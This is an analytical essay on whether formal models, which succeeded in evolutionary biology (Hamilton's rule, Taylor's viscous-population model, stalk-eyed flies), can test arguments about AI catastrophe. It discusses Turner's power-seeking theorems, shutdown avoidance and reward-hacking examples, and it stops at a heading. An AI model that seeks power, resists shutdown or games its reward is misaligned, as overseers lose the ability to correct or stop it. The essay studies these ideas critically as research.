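# Why formal models worked in evolutionary biology, and whether they can work for AI risk

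## The demand for formal models of AI risk

Most arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe are verbal, meaning that they reason from assumptions to a conclusion in ordinary words. In a formal model, the assumptions are stated in mathematics, and the modeller derives the conclusion by calculation or proof. Evolutionary biologists began to replace verbal arguments with formal models in the early twentieth century, and some critics want people who worry about AI to do the same.

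One of these critics is the economist Tyler Cowen. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (April 2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he responded to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks had argued that competing companies and armies will copy whichever AI systems give them an edge, and that many rounds of such copying will leave the world with selfish systems. He put the probability of doom above 80 percent. Cowen could not see what gave the paper's argument such force. He admitted that plenty of his own papers are also strings of verbal arguments, but here he wanted an actual model. He wrote that evolutionary biology is "full of them, as is economics", and asked why nobody had applied them to AI.

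Cowen asked for two assumptions in any such model. The first is that people, at least in the early days, will keep and recommend the AIs that please them, as users did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. The second is that some buyers may want a ruthless assistant, though Cowen does not look for ruthlessness when hiring and doubts that everyone else does. The main question is then how much ruthlessness people would select for, and he found no clear treatment of it in the paper. He found mostly two odd anecdotes about incentives. One was about a dog that pushed children into the Seine so that it could rescue them. The other was the old story about cobras in India, which Cowen thinks is probably false.

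His other assumption was that people can make contracts with AIs, much as they do with employees. In what economists call a principal-agent contract, one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work but cannot see how hard the agent tries. If the agent does not mind risk, the principal can charge a fixed fee and let the agent keep whatever the work brings in. Any income lost through idling is then the agent's own, so it has no reason to idle. An agent that dislikes risk will want some guaranteed pay, which weakens the incentive, so it shirks a little but still does a fair amount. Cowen added that if AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which leads back to the point about pleasing the customer.

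Cowen claims only that both assumptions hold "at least for a while". Hendrycks worries mostly about what happens afterwards, once companies have cut back human oversight to save money. A formal model would have to specify what ends the early period and how fast, which is probably where the two men disagree. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical reply to Hendrycks, makes a similar distinction, doubting that even a ruthless market would favour selfish AIs while people do the planning, but accepting the danger if AIs came to reproduce without human supervision.

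A month later Cowen widened the challenge on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. According to the episode description, reprinted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023), he argued that people worried about AI must make a more convincing case and are too ready to give up freedom because of an uncertain risk. A forum post, *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* (2023), transcribes the key passages. Cowen had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end. He said that anyone can look at the models for Covid and climate change, decide whether they like them, and compare them with data. But in some twenty years of serious talk about AI risk, he said, "there isn't a single model done". Some readers responded with their own models. One commenter on the post argued instead that any mathematics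 at this stage is "pretense of knowledge", because nobody knows which technical path AI will follow or what preferences it would end up with.

Cowen later also asked for a peer-reviewed literature. On Conversations with Tyler's *2025 Retrospective* (2025), he said that people worried about AI should build one because it would show which questions are critical. His example was climate science, where he thought the case for warming had held up under scrutiny but the case that its costs are rising had proved much weaker. He had offered to referee papers for free but had received no requests. By September 2026, Yglesias reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026), Cowen was asking for predictions that an investor could act on. Yglesias replied that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish, along the lines of "buy Nvidia".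 Share prices look like a poor test of AI risk, because they can rise when AI is becoming powerful, and a bet on catastrophe pays nothing if the catastrophe closes the markets.

### The verbal argument

Cowen wants to see roughly the following argument expressed in mathematics. Companies will become able to build AI agents that plan and act at least as well as people, and will have strong reasons to do so. Nobody has a reliable way to give such an agent exactly the goals its builders intend, and an agent with the wrong goals may still look good enough to use. Money, computing power and protection against shutdown help with almost any goal, so an agent with the wrong goals has a reason to acquire them. If such agents are capable enough, people will lose the ability to correct or stop them. Humanity would then lose control of its future and might not survive.

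*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) is the best-known careful version of the argument, with six premises and a deadline of 2070. Carlsmith gave each premise a rough personal probability and multiplied them to get about 5 percent. Such products shrink quickly. For example, six premises at 60 percent each, every one conditional on those before it, give just under 5 percent. A commenter offered the report as an answer to Cowen but doubted that Cowen would like it. That doubt seems fair, because the multiplication is mathematics but the probabilities come from Carlsmith's judgement. Multiplying them also can't show whether wrong goals would lead an AI to seek power, which is the step people dispute.

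That step uses four terms from machine learning. An agent is a system whose actions affect the situations it meets next. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to each state or outcome. Training adjusts the policy, usually in many small steps, until the agent's behaviour scores well.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad describes two experiments that show how either the reward function or the training environment can lead an agent astray. In the first, the reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes were visible, which was a bad stand-in for what the researchers wanted. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In the second, the training environment caused the problem. The agent had to open chests with keys, but it picked up collecting keys as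 a goal alongside opening chests. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad does not think such cases support the conclusion. They involve very simple systems, whereas a language model trained on nearly all of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on a well-known thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system with the goal of quickly curing cancer gives every living person tumours so that it can run trials. GPT-4o rejected the plan and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model understands the objection, but weaker evidence about how an agent would act on its own over a long period, since a model that answers well in a chat may still act badly.

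Thorstad's stronger objection is that agents won't necessarily seek power just because it would help with many of their goals. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe works only if agents want power so much that they would accept completely disempowering humanity to get it. Some theorists have tried to close this gap with proofs. Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem on power-seeking in 2021, so Cowen's "single model" remark was too strong even when he made it, though a theorem about incentives is far from a model of how a catastrophe would happen.

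### Genes, selection and the mathematics that joined them

Cowen's comparison rests on what happened in biology, which takes only a few basic ideas to follow. A gene is a unit of inheritance, and most animals and many plants carry two copies of each, one from each parent. Genes come in variants called alleles. In Gregor Mendel's peas, one allele gave round seeds and another gave wrinkled seeds, and a plant with one of each had round seeds. An allele's frequency is its share of all copies of that gene in a population. Selection occurs when carriers of some alleles reproduce more than others because they are better suited to the environment, which changes the allele frequencies.

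Darwin did not know any of this about inheritance, so he had no good answer to an objection Fleeming Jenkin raised in 1867. Jenkin argued that offspring are a blend of their parents, with a tall and a short parent having children of medium height. This blending would make a population uniform within a few generations, long before selection could build anything complex out of the differences.

G.H. Hardy and Wilhelm Weinberg independently found the answer in 1908 with a short calculation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Population Genetics* (2006) sets out. If 70 percent of the gene copies are of the round allele and 30 percent of the wrinkled one, and plants mate at random in a large population, then 49 percent of the offspring get two round copies (0.7 × 0.7), 9 percent get two wrinkled copies (0.3 × 0.3), and the remaining 42 percent get one of each. The wrinkled allele's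 share among the offspring is the 9 percent plus half of the 42 percent, which is 30 percent again, so mixing has not destroyed any of the variation. The calculation can also include selection. If plants with wrinkled seeds left no offspring at all, the wrinkled allele would fall from 30 percent to about 23 percent in one generation, because the plants with one copy of each would still pass it on.

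For some years after biologists rediscovered Mendel's work in 1900, many of them thought that Mendel and Darwin could not both be right. Mendel's traits came in sharp alternatives, while Darwin's theory seemed to need smooth variation in things like height. In 1918 R.A. Fisher showed that if many genes each make a small difference to height, the heights in a population will roughly follow a bell curve. Over the 1920s and early 1930s, Fisher, J.B.S. Haldane and Sewall Wright worked out how selection, mutation and chance would change a population that inherits by Mendel's rules. Their work joined the two theories and replaced verbal arguments about what selection could do with explicit mathematics. They had very little data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the gene was then a purely theoretical entity, and the field stayed essentially theoretical for decades.

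### Logic and fit

Someone assumes that a train leaves at 9:00 and that the walk to the station takes 20 minutes, and concludes that they can leave the house at 8:45. Addition shows that they would arrive at 9:05, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the assumptions. This is a check of logic, and it can be done without going to the station. A check of fit tests whether the assumptions are true, which here takes a current timetable and a watch. A traveller who leaves at 8:35 has reasoned correctly but will still miss the train if it has been rescheduled to 8:50.

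Early biologists made both kinds of mistake. Jenkin reasoned correctly from the assumption that inheritance blends, but the assumption was false, and it took experiments on real organisms to establish that. The belief that Mendelian inheritance ruled out smooth variation was an error of logic, which Fisher could expose with mathematics alone. Biologists now call a model built to check logic, rather than to predict measurements, a proof-of-concept model.

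A model used to evaluate an argument can be inaccurate, as long as it includes the features the argument depends on. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) illustrates this with an example in which Alice wants to launch a rocket at the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss, because it points at where the Moon is now and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. To evaluate Bob's argument, they need a model in which the Moon moves and the rocket takes time to arrive, but the model doesn't have to predict the flight, which might take mathematics that neither of them understands. The paper applies the same standard to AI. If a model gives the agent two actions labelled "help" and "harm", it can't be used to find out whether people are able to specify harm, because the modeller has already specified it.

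The complaint about pretence of knowledge is therefore a strong objection to a model meant to forecast what AI will do, but a much weaker one to a model meant to test whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Cowen's request doesn't distinguish between the two. A theorist could satisfy "Let us see their assumptions" without data, but a model comparable to the Covid models he cites would need data.

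### Four conditions

Biology may have been an unusually favourable case for formal models. At least four conditions could have helped models there correct verbal arguments, by showing that an argument fails or needs a further assumption. Sceptics who think such models have little to offer on AI risk and defenders who want more of them disagree about each condition.

One difference is that biologists can observe populations and test predictions in them. Sceptics point out that the AI systems at issue do not exist yet and that, as Kovarik and colleagues observe, the hypothesis that AI would cause human extinction should not be tested by experiment. Defenders answer that Fisher, Haldane and Wright also had hardly any data, and that checking whether an argument is logical does not require data.

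Biology also has mechanisms that stay the same while people model them. Peas still pass on their alleles as they did in Mendel's garden, but sceptics expect new training methods to make any model of AI obsolete within a few years. Defenders reply that the verbal argument is about goals and power and does not depend on a particular training method.

Another issue is agreement on state variables, the quantities that a model tracks over time. Population geneticists could settle on allele frequencies. Sceptics see no comparable quantity for an AI system's power or goals, but defenders think a field comes to agree on one when people propose candidates and others criticise them.

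The last condition is time. Other researchers have had about a century to find the mistakes in the early models of evolution. Sceptics doubt that researchers will have that long to find the mistakes in models of AI risk, while defenders such as Cowen argue that the shortage of time is why researchers should have started publishing years ago.

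## How a formal model corrects a verbal argument in biology

*Not Just a Theory* (Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues, 2014) argues that many models in biology are meant to test verbal arguments, and that the common request to test them against data misunderstands their purpose. Such a proof-of-concept model calculates what follows from the argument's assumptions. If the result differs from what the biologist expected, the verbal reasoning contained a mistake. An experiment can't check whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions.

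Biologists still need data to check whether a model fits a real population. For instance, they have compared the predictions of theories about the ratio of sons to daughters with living populations. A poor match would mean that those populations don't meet the model's assumptions, but the mathematics would still be correct.

Servedio and colleagues write that when the calculated and verbal predictions disagree, "that form of the hypothesis is disproved". Only that form is ruled out, because the expected outcome may still happen for some other reason. The disproof also depends on the theorist having put the right assumptions into the equations. Someone who made the verbal argument can always reply that the model left out what they had in mind, and verbal arguments are often so vague that this is hard to settle.

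### Three kinds of assumption

Servedio and colleagues sort a model's assumptions into critical, exploratory and logistical ones to keep track of what the model tests. Their example is William Rice's 1984 model. In many species males and females look different, and one explanation is that some alleles help one sex and harm the other, which can preserve the difference. For instance, an allele for bright feathers might help a male attract mates but make a female easier for hawks to see.

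Critical assumptions are part of the hypothesis, so a theorist who changes one is testing a different hypothesis. Rice's model has two. The first is that, at some gene, one allele gives males higher fitness (roughly, more surviving offspring) while a different allele gives females higher fitness. The second is that the visible difference between the sexes exists because the population carries both alleles. If observation can't support a model's critical assumptions, Servedio and colleagues consider the modeling exercise biologically meaningless, however good the mathematics.

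Exploratory assumptions may affect the result but are not at the core of the hypothesis, so the theorist varies them to see whether they matter. Rice varied whether an allele is dominant, meaning that a single copy is enough to produce its full effect, and whether the gene lies on a sex chromosome. Dominance affected the conditions for keeping the sexes different only if the gene was on a sex chromosome. This makes sense, at least for animals with X and Y chromosomes. A male has only one X, so most alleles on it take effect in him, whereas in a female a dominant allele on the other X can hide them.

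Logistical assumptions make the mathematics manageable. Rice assumed that the population is infinitely large, that animals mate at random, and that generations do not overlap. No real population is infinite, but theorists had used these assumptions in so many models that they had a good idea of how each one affected the results. Servedio and colleagues compare them to the artificial conditions in a laboratory. A simplification is acceptable if it doesn't change the result qualitatively, and theorists should tell readers how confident they are that it doesn't. Servedio and colleagues suspect that much of the doubt about models comes from distrust of logistical assumptions.

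### Altruism among neighbours

Biologists call a behaviour altruistic if it lowers the actor's own number of offspring and raises someone else's. Selection ought to remove such behaviour. In 1964 W.D. Hamilton explained why it sometimes doesn't. An altruist's relatives are likely to carry copies of the same alleles, so an allele for altruism can spread if the benefits go to relatives. By Hamilton's rule, helping spreads if bR > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipients gain, and R is the recipients' relatedness to the helper. Relatedness is 1 for a genetic copy and 0 for a random member of the population.

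Hamilton also suggested that animals needn't recognise their relatives. If they settle close to their birthplace, many of their neighbours will be family, so even indiscriminate help will often reach kin. Kanwal and Gardner (2022) point out in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* that this could explain altruism even in microorganisms, which are less likely to be able to recognise kin. According to Servedio and colleagues, biologists long assumed, often without giving a reason, that limited dispersal alone was enough to favour altruism.

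Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, checked this assumption with a model. ("Viscous" was Hamilton's word for populations whose members move slowly from their birthplace.) The population lives on an endless number of patches, each with room for N breeding females. In the simplest version there are no males, and every daughter is a genetic copy of her mother. Each generation goes through the same steps:

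1. A female may help her patch. Helping costs her c offspring and produces b extra offspring, which the N females on the patch, including her, share equally on average.
2. The females breed and die.
3. A fraction m of the offspring move to distant patches, and the rest stay.
4. On each patch, locals and newcomers compete on equal terms for the N breeding places.

To apply Hamilton's rule, one has to know how closely related neighbours are. Pick two offspring from the same patch. They have the same mother with probability 1/N, in which case their relatedness is 1. Otherwise they have different mothers, who can be related only if both grew up on the patch. Each mother did so with probability 1 − m, so both did with probability (1 − m)², which Taylor's algebra treats as a single quantity, here called a. Two mothers who grew up on the same patch are on average as closely related as any two offspring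 from it, so their relatedness is also R. This gives

R = 1/N + ((N − 1)/N) × aR

and solving for R gives

R = 1/(N − (N − 1)a).

Suppose a patch has ten females and one in ten of their offspring leaves. Then a is 0.81 and R is about 0.37, not far below the one half for ordinary brothers and sisters. According to the old verbal argument, which relies on the rule bR > c, helping that costs one offspring should spread once b passes about 2.7.

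The trouble is that the patch still has only ten breeding places. Helping adds b − c offspring to the patch, and those that stay and win a place take it from others. An extra offspring stays with probability 1 − m. The one it displaces is a local with probability 1 − m, and a displaced local has relatedness R to the helper. The expected loss is therefore a(b − c)R, and helping spreads only if

bR − c − a(b − c)R > 0.

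Suppose a helper gives up one offspring and her patch gains five. Those five are worth 5 × 0.37, or about 1.85, to her, so without competition her net gain would be about 0.85. But the patch now has four more offspring, which displace about 3.2 locals, and that loss is worth about 1.2 to her. This leaves her with a net loss of about 0.35, so selection removes the behaviour.

A little algebra turns this into a general result. Collecting the terms in b and c gives bR(1 − a) > c(1 − aR). Rearranging the equation for relatedness gives NR(1 − a) = 1 − aR. Substituting the left side of that for 1 − aR puts R(1 − a) on both sides of the condition, and dividing by it leaves

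b/N > c.

The migration rate m has dropped out. The quantity b/N is the helper's own share of the benefit, so helping spreads only if the helper gains more than she pays, which means that it isn't really altruism. For groups of ten and a cost of one, b has to exceed 10, whatever the migration rate:

| Fraction of offspring that leave (m) | Relatedness (R) | Benefit needed, ignoring competition | Benefit needed, counting competition |
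|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 10 | 10 |

The verbal argument is weakest for populations whose members hardly move, although it seems most convincing there. Neighbours in these populations are very closely related, but they also compete almost entirely with one another. Taylor derived the same condition for species with two sexes, including those with the unusual genetics of ants, bees and wasps.

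Others had noticed before Taylor that relatives compete. In a second paper that year, *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment*, Taylor pointed out that Hamilton had mentioned the problem in 1964, crediting J.B.S. Haldane, and returned to it in 1971. Alan Grafen discussed it in the 1980s. David Wilson and colleagues had found the cancellation in a computer simulation, which prompted Taylor's work. So biologists already knew that staying at home has both an advantage and a disadvantage for altruists, but a verbal argument makes it very hard to tell that the two are exactly equal. Taylor observed that verbal accounts tended to consider only relatedness, whereas anyone who builds a model with a fixed number of breeding places has to count the offspring who lose a place.

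*Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) explains that Hamilton's rule still gives the right answer after the correction if biologists measure relatedness against the local competitors instead of the whole population. In the example, the recipients have an average relatedness of 0.37 to the helper, and the offspring they compete with have about 0.30. The recipients' advantage is therefore 0.07 out of a possible 0.70 (1 − 0.30), or one tenth, which is 1/N. Replacing R with 1/N gives b/N > c.

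### What the cancellation depends on

Taylor's result refutes the claim that limited dispersal is enough on its own for altruism to evolve. Altruism can still evolve among neighbours who stay put, and Taylor gave an example in the original paper. Suppose that only the timing changes, so that each female has k offspring and these help one another just before some of them leave. The condition for helping to spread is still b/N > c, but kN individuals now share the benefit, so each helper gets back only b/(kN). With ten females and five offspring each, an act that costs 1 and produces a benefit of 11 will spread even though it is altruistic, since the helper recovers only 0.22.

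The fixed number of breeding places matters too. If a patch can expand to make room for the extra offspring, they displace fewer relatives and altruism does better. Hamilton had called this elastic expansion. Taylor noted that no patch can expand indefinitely, so an altruistic allele would have to keep spreading to new patches with room to grow.

The most awkward exception involves one of Rice's logistical assumptions. Taylor had also assumed that mothers die before their daughters breed. By the late 1990s, several simulations were finding more altruism than the cancellation allows, and in many of them some breeders survived into the next generation. Taylor and Irwin (2000), in *Overlapping generations can promote altruistic behavior*, added this survival to the patch model. If s is the probability that a breeder survives and h is the probability that a breeder is local, then help that raises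 fertility spreads when

b/c > N − (N − 1) × 2hs/((1 + h)(1 + s)).

When s = 0, the threshold is N, as before. With ten breeders, h = 0.9 and a survival rate of one half, the threshold falls from 10 to about 7.2. If the help instead improves the recipients' survival, the threshold rises above 10, because a survivor keeps a place on the home patch that a relative might have taken.

Kanwal and Gardner changed another assumption, that offspring are equally likely to leave a patch however crowded it is. They found that selection favours leaving more often when the patch is crowded, so that each patch keeps the same number of offspring and the rest leave. Extra offspring produced by altruism then don't displace relatives at home. With ten breeders per patch and one in five migrants dying on the way, their formula gives a threshold of about 4.7 instead of 10. Altruism also did better where dispersal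 was limited in their 25 simulations, each with 50,000 breeders. With this change, the old verbal argument reaches the right conclusion, although it still leaves out competition.

Whitlock (2011) sensibly concluded that local competition is important but exactly cancels the benefits of helping kin only under restrictive conditions. This is a weaker claim than the equation b/N > c first suggests, but it still corrects the verbal argument, because anyone who argues from relatedness to altruism must now say who competes with whom.

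### Stalk-eyed flies

Male stalk-eyed flies have their eyes at the ends of long stalks, and in some species the eyes are farther apart than the body is long. Females prefer males with long stalks. One possible reason involves a driver, a genetic element that some males carry on their X chromosome. It destroys sperm with a Y chromosome, so these males father almost only daughters. Where drivers are common, males are scarce and a son will on average have more offspring than a daughter. A female would therefore benefit from avoiding males with a driver if she could recognise them.

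Gerald Wilkinson and colleagues bred flies for shorter or longer stalks over many generations, and found that selection for short stalks could produce males who fathered unusually few sons. In 1998 they suggested that long stalks were a sign of a Y chromosome that resists the driver. Reinhold and colleagues modeled this idea the following year. According to Servedio and colleagues, the model showed that females who chose males with resistant Y chromosomes would have lower fitness than females who didn't choose, so the preference would not evolve. The explanation that long stalks go with an X chromosome that has no driver did work.

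Lande and Wilkinson (1999), in *Models of sex-ratio meiotic drive and sexual selection in stalk-eyed flies*, worked out what this explanation requires. They followed 42 genotypes, which combined a driver and a stalk-length gene on the X with a preference gene on another chromosome. The difficulty is recombination, the exchange of segments between a female's two X chromosomes when she makes eggs. It can move an allele for long stalks from an ordinary X to one with a driver, and long stalks then stop being a reliable sign of a driver-free male. With no recombination, the preference spread through nearly the whole population and the driver disappeared. With a recombination rate of 1 percent, the preference hardly changed, much as if there had been no driver. At a rate of about five in a million, the preference spread substantially and the driver recovered, so the process could start again with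 the next mutation for longer stalks.

The models gave geneticists something specific to look for. In *Genetic linkage between a sexually selected trait and X chromosome meiotic drive*, Johns, Wolfenbarger and Wilkinson (2005) analysed 1,228 flies and found that a region of the X, 1.3 centimorgans from the driver, explained 36 percent of the variation in male eyespan. A centimorgan corresponds to roughly 1 percent recombination, so on an ordinary chromosome the region and the driver would probably be too far apart for the explanation to work. But the study also found that an X with a driver recombines much less with an ordinary X. Servedio and colleagues attribute this to an inversion, a flipped stretch of chromosome that can no longer exchange segments normally.

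The data alone would have ruled out the first explanation. Lande and Wilkinson already mentioned unpublished crosses in which the Y chromosome had no effect on eyespan, and Wolfenbarger and Wilkinson (2001) gave the details in *Sex-linked expression of a sexually selected trait in the stalk-eyed fly*. After 31 generations of selection, the X accounted for about a quarter of the difference between long-stalked and short-stalked lines, and they found no detectable effect of the Y. The model showed that the explanation would have failed even if the genes had been on the Y, so there was no point in looking for another species where they were.

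The genetic mapping had used only two laboratory lines, so the link between stalks and the driver might have been a coincidence. For *Male eyespan size is associated with meiotic drive in wild stalk-eyed flies* (2014), Cotton, Földvári and colleagues later caught 134 wild males in Malaysia and mated them with laboratory females. Twenty-five of the males had significantly more daughters than sons. Males with short stalks for their body size tended to have more daughters, although there was no such pattern for eyespan alone. This fits the second explanation well, but an association in living flies can't show that the preference began this way.

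### Possible and common

Readers can easily overinterpret results like these. Servedio and colleagues warn that a theorist can map out the conditions under which something evolves without settling whether that range of conditions is "big" or "little". A reader told only that something "can evolve" doesn't know which is true. They add that hurried readers tend to generalise beyond what a model covers, and that later papers may then cite the exaggerated version. The problem is worse for readers who can't follow the equations.

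The size of a range in a model isn't a good guide to how easily real populations fall within it, either. For the flies, the preference evolved at recombination rates near zero but not at 1 percent. Real flies can easily fall within that narrow range because inversions are common in flies and often reduce recombination to one in 10,000 or less. Lande and Wilkinson knew this from decades of work on fruit flies. Someone with the same equations and no knowledge of fly chromosomes might reasonably have dismissed the explanation.

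An effect can also occur under a narrower range of conditions in nature than a verbal argument suggests. Biologists long thought that conflict between species, such as that between parasites and their hosts, helps to explain why sexual reproduction is so widespread. Servedio and colleagues describe a 2004 model by Sarah Otto and Scott Nuismer in which such conflict favours sex only in particular circumstances, which are probably rare. Judging how rare they are takes more than the mathematics, because it depends on what biologists believe about real species.

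### What came from data and what came from logic

The step from Taylor's life cycle to b/N > c is pure algebra, so a mathematician could check it without knowing any biology, and field observations could not overturn it. The life cycle itself, though, reflects biologists' observations that offspring often settle near their birthplace, that neighbours interact, and that animals compete for limited places to breed. Without those observations, the algebra would still be correct, but there would be no reason to apply it to real animals. Taylor also relied on Hamilton's method of counting effects on relatives, and used a kind of patch model that Sewall Wright had developed decades earlier.

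The fly example depended more on data. Breeding experiments raised the question, and earlier genetic work had shown how drivers destroy sperm. Lande and Wilkinson also had to choose numbers for their calculations, such as the assumption that 98 percent of a driver-carrying male's offspring are daughters. They then used logic to rule out one explanation and identify a condition that another would have to meet, but researchers needed crosses and genetic mapping to find out whether flies meet it.

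The role of earlier work is easiest to overlook in logistical assumptions. For instance, assuming an infinite population leaves out chance, and biologists could judge when this was safe because Wright and others had already calculated what chance does in small populations. Servedio and colleagues call such assumptions "common and well-understood", but biologists understand them because many earlier models each relaxed an assumption and showed what changed.

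Even this experience wasn't fully reliable. Their list of ordinary simplifications in Rice's model includes the assumption that generations don't overlap, yet that assumption is one of the things that make Taylor's cancellation exact. Theorists needed eight years and a series of puzzling simulations to trace its effect, even though many people in the field were working on closely related models. In a field without many related models, a theorist can still do the algebra correctly but will find it much harder to tell whether a surprising result comes from the hypothesis or from a simplification.

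## The power-seeking theorems as a check on arguments about AI

Research on AI risk is such a field, and it has no catastrophe to compare its models with, so it is a good place to test whether checking the logic of a verbal argument can correct it without data. Its most developed mathematics concerns the step from wrong goals to seeking power. That step relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with almost any goal will want power. Power here includes acquiring resources, staying switched on and keeping their present goals. Critics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun have answered that people who expect this are imagining machines as humans.

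Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify this dispute with proofs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). The final version, from 2021, contains the theorem that most later work has built on or criticised.

### How the model measures power

The model is a Markov decision process, which researchers commonly use to describe agents that learn from rewards. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and action alone. At every step, the agent collects the reward of its current state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate g, which is between 0 and 1. If g is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step from now and 0.81 two steps from now. An optimal policy collects the largest possible discounted total, and V*(s) is that total for an agent that starts in state s.

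Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they imagine drawing reward functions at random, work out how well an optimal agent would do under each, and take the average:

power of s = ((1 − g)/g) × the expected value of (V*(s) − R(s)).

R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. Without the fraction, power would usually grow without limit as g approached 1.

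Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that has shut down stays in that state forever and collects its reward, R, at every step, for a total of R/(1 − g). Subtracting the present R leaves gR/(1 − g), and multiplying by (1 − g)/g leaves R, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there will choose the better one, and the larger of two such rewards is 2/3 on average. With k states to choose from, the average is k/(k + 1), so power rises towards 1 as the number of options grows. The formula does not include other people or what the agent might take from them.

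### What "most goals" means

These averages depend on how one draws the rewards. If every reward function in the draw rewarded only the shutdown state, shutdown would be the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that held for any draw, so they took a reward function and considered every way of assigning its numbers to the states. They use "most reward functions" to mean most of these assignments.

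In a simple example, an agent must choose among four exits. One leads to shutdown and the others lead to states A, B and C, and the agent stays forever wherever it goes. If the rewards for the four states are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, each state is equally likely to have the largest, so shutdown is best one time in four. Counting relabellings gives the same answer without any probabilities. The rewards 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 0.9 in six of them. Any other four different numbers would also give six out of 24.

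The general proof works by swapping rewards. In any assignment where shutdown has the highest reward, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and A makes A best. Every assignment that makes shutdown best therefore has a partner that makes A best, so shutdown can't be best more often than A, let alone more often than A, B and C together. Similar reasoning works for larger environments if the final states reachable after one action include a relabelled copy of those reachable after another. The 2021 theorem guarantees only that avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of the relabellings, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised that bound to three-quarters for an example much like the junction.

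The result also depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose a corridor separates the junction from A, B and C. An agent with g = 0 cares only about the next state, so it compares shutdown with the corridor, and each is better under half of the reward functions. Turner and colleagues proved their result about shutdown for g = 1, where the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. In the video game Pac-Man, such an agent would avoid dying immediately under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the real score, because a living player can still reach thousands of final positions instead of just one.

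Turner and colleagues found a case in which the best policy usually leads away from power. An agent chooses between a position with power 3/4 and one with power 2/3. Every final state that can be reached from the weaker position can also be reached from the stronger one. But when rewards are random, going to the stronger position is best only a third of the time, because otherwise it is a detour. A position can therefore be better on average without being the better choice for most goals, which is easy to miss in a verbal argument.

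Turner and colleagues proved their theorem for optimal policies in environments that the agent can observe completely. They warned that trained agents are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent cannot observe everything, and they did not claim to have proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. They also noted that designers try to choose good reward functions, so some relabellings are more likely than others. They only conjectured that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else. Turner has since come to doubt how much we can learn about trained systems from the theorems.

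### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad accepts the theorem but disputes what people conclude from it. He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- Goal realization: power would improve the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

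The argument for catastrophe depends on catastrophic goal pursuit, which a theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't establish. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it was trying to. The measure of power doesn't establish catastrophic goal pursuit either, because an agent has power in this sense if it is in a good position to achieve its goals, and its goal could be to save the whales.

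Thorstad's most striking objection applies the theorem to a modified example. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does harmless things like counting sheep. Suppose the exit to shutdown at the junction now leads to a Dreamland of 97 rooms, while A, B and C remain as they were. The agent could settle in any of 100 places, and under random rewards the best of them is in Dreamland 97 percent of the time. The same reasoning that implied most agents would avoid shutdown now implies that most would enter Dreamland and spend their time on harmless activities.

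Anyone who relies on the theorem faces a dilemma. If they accept the prediction, AI developers have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless, so the threat isn't lasting. If they reject it because a clever agent would see that the rooms for counting sheep are much alike, they give up the method of counting that made shutdown look unlikely. If all 97 rooms must have the same reward, Dreamland is best only 25 percent of the time, although the agent's situation hasn't changed. The result is reversed by a change in how the modeller divides the world into states, which looks like a merely logistical assumption.

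A defender could reply that companies build agents to do work in the outside world and would soon retrain one that preferred counting sheep. The agents they keep would care about the outside world, which an agent can affect only while it is running, so every room in Dreamland would be about as bad as shutdown. This seems right as far as it goes, but the argument now relies on an assumption about the goals that commercial training produces, instead of on counting reward functions. That assumption could fail. For instance, an agent that cares only about finishing today's job has no reason to mind being switched off tonight.

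Thorstad's last objection is that relabelled goals may be nothing like the goals an agent could easily have ended up with. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swap the values of those two outcomes, we get someone who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad had an even chance of becoming that person. If he could also blackmail or murder her, helping would be best in only a quarter of the relabellings instead of half, but having more crimes available doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. He thinks the same is true of an AI system that learns values reasonably well from reasonable training data.

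### Desires drawn at random

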